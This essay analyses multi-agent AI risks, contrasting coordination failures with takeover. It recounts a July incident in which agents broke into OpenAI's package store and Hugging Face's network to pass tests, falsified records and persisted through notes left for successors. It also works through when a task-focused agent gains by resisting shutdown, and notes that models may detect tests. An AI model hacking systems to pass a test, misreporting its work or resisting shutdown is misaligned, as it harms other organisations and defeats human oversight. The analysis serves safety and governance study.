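Agents can also cause harm even when each one behaves sensibly. Suppose ten agents share 1,000 credits a day for an outside service, and each uses 150. Together they would use 1,500, so at a steady rate the credits run out after 16 hours and all ten agents stop. Reid and colleagues cite experiments called GovSim, in which language models shared a simulated fishery, pasture or similar resource. With neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable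 strategy was available.

A takeover by the five-step route requires agents that have an aim that conflicts with human control and are willing to act against people who try to stop them. The aim need not be power itself, since power is useful for many other purposes.

### What tests of single agents can miss

A test of any one of the ten agents would have found nothing wrong, because 150 credits is well within the limit. The problem exists only when they run together. A company could test agents in pairs, but 12 agents form 66 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400. Groups also behave differently from one run to the next, so each test needs many repetitions.

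Adding a second model as a check may help less than it seems. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A company that trusted any answer two models agreed on would miss most of the errors they both made.

A commenter in the forum discussion *no amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* doubts that groups of agents need separate attention, arguing that the July attack had no group dynamic. In the commenter's view, every agent already prioritized its goal over obeying the law or avoiding damage, and the first task is to fix that in each model.

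The commenter is right that many of the agents knew they were exceeding their limits. But being in a group also changed what they did. False beliefs and stolen logins spread on the message board, and at least one agent cited its peers' participation as a reason to continue. Without the message board, an agent with the same disposition might have cheated alone and not attacked another company.

Tests of single agents are more useful for finding an aim that could lead to a takeover, since one model may have such an aim before it interacts with any others. The main difficulty is that a model might detect that it is being tested and behave well.

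### Ability, recovery and evidence

Weak systems can cause coordination failures. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were much simpler than language models and could not message one another. A takeover would require agents that could withstand engineers, police and armies. Using less capable models therefore reduces the risk of a takeover much more than the risk of high prices.

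People can usually stop a coordination failure by switching off the agents or changing the rules, but they cannot always undo the harm. Once an agent has sent money or data to another organisation, its owner can get it back only through cooperation or the courts, which take far longer than the transfer did. Hugging Face could shut the July agents out of its servers, but it could not take back the private code they had already downloaded. If a failure spreads through many companies, no single company can stop all of it.

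In a takeover, the agents would resist efforts to regain control. They could learn from each failed attempt to remove them and prepare for the next. Coordination failures such as a runaway price or an empty credit account cannot adapt in this way.

The evidence for the two risks also differs. Researchers have observed coordination failures often enough to count them. One study that Reid and colleagues cite found that about a third of failures in multi-agent systems came from miscoordination between agents. There are probably many more incidents than the public knows about, because companies find many failures internally and have little reason to publish them. No AI takeover has happened, so researchers have to infer that risk from tests of separate abilities and from arguments about how those abilities would combine.

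### How a narrow purpose could lead to resistance

A group of agents could start with a modest purpose and still become dangerous if it gained access to important systems, a way to outlast its members, and a reason to avoid shutdown. The events of July provided strong evidence of access and some evidence of persistence, but little evidence that the agents wanted to avoid shutdown.

The agents obtained administrator control of OpenAI's package store and broke into another company's systems. OpenAI reports that they also used stolen credentials to connect an outside machine to Hugging Face's private network. They did this to pass a test, but the same access would have been as useful for other purposes.

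The agents were only partly able to persist. In June, an agent created a permanent user account in the package store, and in July the agents installed a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new instructions every five seconds. People removed the account and the program, but the agents that regained control on 19 July needed only the material that earlier agents had left in storage. A group can therefore persist through the material it leaves behind, even if all its members have stopped.

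The agents showed little attachment to their own survival, since some volunteered for experiments that could end their runs. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that found a login had expired, considered making a new one and decided to wait. But the agents did try to keep their project going by handing their notes to successors.

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) observes that the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. Cotra thinks they easily could have done both if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of an automated scorer. It is plausible that they could have hidden their actions better, since they had already learned to falsify parts of their records. But agents that hide a cheat until their test is over do not necessarily aim to stay hidden afterwards.

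The agents might have a reason to stay if the company kept giving similar tests. Each new batch would want the cheats that the last batch had collected, so all of them would benefit if people never found the store. The group could then last for months, even though each agent's aim lasts only one run.

A simple calculation shows when a narrow aim could give agents a reason to resist shutdown. Suppose a group has a chance s of completing its task before people stop it, and a higher chance t if it keeps running. If it resists, people catch it with probability d, and it then fails. An agent that cares only about the task does better by resisting if

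(1 − d)t > s, or equivalently d < 1 − s/t.

If s is 20% and t is 80%, resisting is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is at least 75%. If the task is impossible by permitted means, s is zero, and resisting is worthwhile unless getting caught is certain. Impossible tasks may therefore encourage resistance to shutdown as well as cheating.

One possible remedy is to give agents half marks for reporting that a task is impossible, which would make stopping worth 50% instead of zero. With t at 80%, resisting would then be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught were below 37.5%. But agents might also report hard tasks as impossible. An agent that also cared about obeying people would have less reason to resist in every version of the example.

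### Whether control lost by accident is any different

Critics of the distinction could point out that people may lose control just as permanently to agents that were never trying to seize power. In the production web scenario, the agents keep their position because people depend on them. An agent told to keep a website online no matter what might copy itself to many machines, and its owner might lose track of the copies. They could be as hard to remove as the copies of an agent that was trying to seize power.

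Reid and colleagues describe ways an advantage could become entrenched without anyone planning it. More capable agents tend to get better results in negotiations, so they may earn more money, buy more computing power and become more capable still. If one group's wealth grew by 10% a month relative to its rivals', the ratio between them would be almost ten times as large after two years. Reputation could work similarly, since agents with good ratings attract more business and so collect more ratings.

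Agents are also starting to build the systems that other agents use. Reid and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute found signs of AI authorship in 6% of certain tool servers in early 2025 and in 62% a year later. If people stopped understanding these tools, they might be unable to replace them, even though nobody had tried to make them irreplaceable.

The critics are right that accidental loss of control can be as severe as an AI seizing power. The distinction is still useful because it helps people predict what will happen when they try to regain control. Engineers can remove a forgotten copy of an agent once they find it, while an agent that seeks power may have prepared for the search. The distinction should not be treated as permanent, though, because a group of agents that caused harm by accident could later begin to resist if its members learned that shutdown would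 stop them from finishing their work.

### Rules for agents from different organisations

The Australian government's August 2026 framework, by Reid and colleagues, sorts groups of agents by how much authority they share. It is meant to identify who can act on each risk and makes no policy recommendations.

| Setting | Example | Who can act |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | A company's travel assistant and booking agent | The company |
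| Several organisations accept shared rules | Sellers' agents in an online marketplace | Each company, and whoever runs the marketplace |
| No common authority | Agents that meet on the open internet | Each company for its own agents, and voluntary groups for the rest |

In the first setting, small design choices can prevent a lot of trouble. In one of the framework's examples, an assistant writes a sentence asking a booking agent for flights to Sydney but omits the departure city. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to fill in a form instead, a blank field for the departure airport would prompt the booking agent to ask.

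Forms are less reliable between companies, because two companies may use a word such as "deadline" differently. Shared rules can define such words, limit the use of common resources and name someone to settle disputes. They can also require companies to test their agents together, since no company can inspect a competitor's agents on its own.

Reid and colleagues argue that voluntary restraint will not protect a shared resource because agents that hold back will lose out to those that take more, so limits have to apply to all agents. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) make the same point with a story about 100 fishing boats. The boats receive a radio warning to turn back because of whales, and 90 obey. The other ten return with a full catch, and Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

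If a tenth of the captains who still obeyed gave up after each trip, only about 31 of the original 90 would be left after ten trips. Cautious AI agents could dwindle in the same way even if no agent changed its values, because owners might replace them with more profitable ones. Bariach concludes that people should invest as seriously in the conditions under which agents interact as in aligning each family of models, but still considers training safe agents essential and expects a world with more of them to be safer.

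Even a few badly behaved agents can affect many others. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which adding one persuasive, hostile agent to a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Aligning the other agents would not necessarily fix this, since a well-intentioned agent can still be deceived.

Common rules are hardest to establish on the open internet. Technical standards for proving an agent's identity exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to one Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates. Payment companies have begun to address the problem, and in January 2026 Mastercard launched a system in Australia that lets the shop and banks involved recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase.

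Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between them. He would divide authority among several institutions, as markets do, and suggests asking whether a person harmed by many agents' combined actions can reach someone with the power to remedy the harm. In the fishing boat example, whoever had that power would need authority over all 100 captains.

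### Which remedy suits which risk

Rules like these work only if agents follow them or someone can enforce them. A marketplace can suspend a seller's agent for fixing prices, but a group of agents that had already taken control of the marketplace could ignore the suspension. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that preventing agents from copying themselves and evading shutdown is near the limit of what the organisations using them can do. Those organisations can limit how much an agent spends and how many copies it makes, or choose a less capable model.

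| Risk | Rules for interaction | Aligning each model | Limiting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | Strong: shared terms and clear roles | Weak: the agents already mean well | Reduces the damage |
| Conflict between owners' aims | Strong: limits and a way to settle disputes | Partial: agents may fight less harshly | Reduces the damage |
| Collusion | Partial: penalties can make it unprofitable | Partial: agents may refuse to join | Partial: some collusion needs no special access |
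| Gradual dependence on AI | Partial: law and competition policy | Weak: obedient agents can still displace people | Strong early on, costly later |
| Agents seeking power | Weak once agents can defy enforcement | Strong if it works | Strong while the barriers hold |

Of the three remedies, only aligning each model could remove the wish to resist. The other two make resistance harder or less rewarding. Krishnan (2026), in *How to control an agent swarm*, attributes the July attack to missing guardrails, gullible models and reward hacking. He notes that OpenAI's usual product settings would have prevented most of the hacking, but that this does not show whether the agents would still have wanted to do it.

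Limiting access helps with nearly every risk because an agent with fewer permissions can do less damage, whatever its goals. OpenAI's plan after July assumes that an agent may break into any one part of its research systems, and adds independent barriers so that one failure does not expose the rest. But the plan covers only OpenAI's own systems, so it cannot stop agents from two other companies from fixing prices or misunderstanding each other.

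Limits are also most useful before people come to depend on the agents. A company can easily deny an experimental agent access to its bank account, but it would struggle to do the same to agents that already pay all its staff and suppliers.

### Why a ban on communication would not be enough

A ban on messages between agents would have prevented the July message board if the company could have enforced it. It would also prevent much of the work people want agents to do, such as dividing a job among subagents or negotiating with a supplier's agent.

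A ban on communication among agents could also make some failures worse. The rival Claude agents needed notes to end their conflict, and the AI Village agents would have benefited from a reliable way to ask where the contact list had come from.

A company would also find it hard to make the ban complete. Agents can affect one another through anything that one can change and another can see, including shared files and public prices. Suppose a system has ten such routes, and a company has a 95% chance of closing each one properly. If the failures are independent, the chance that it closes all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one stays open. One open route may be enough for agents to rebuild a message board, as they did in July.

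Even a perfect ban on communication among agents would not stop copies of a model from making the same choice for the same reason, or prevent people from gradually handing decisions to agents that never communicate. Strict isolation still makes sense for short tests in which the agents have no reason to work together, such as the one OpenAI ran in July. When agents need to work together, a company can allow the messages the job requires and restrict what any agent can do after reading them.
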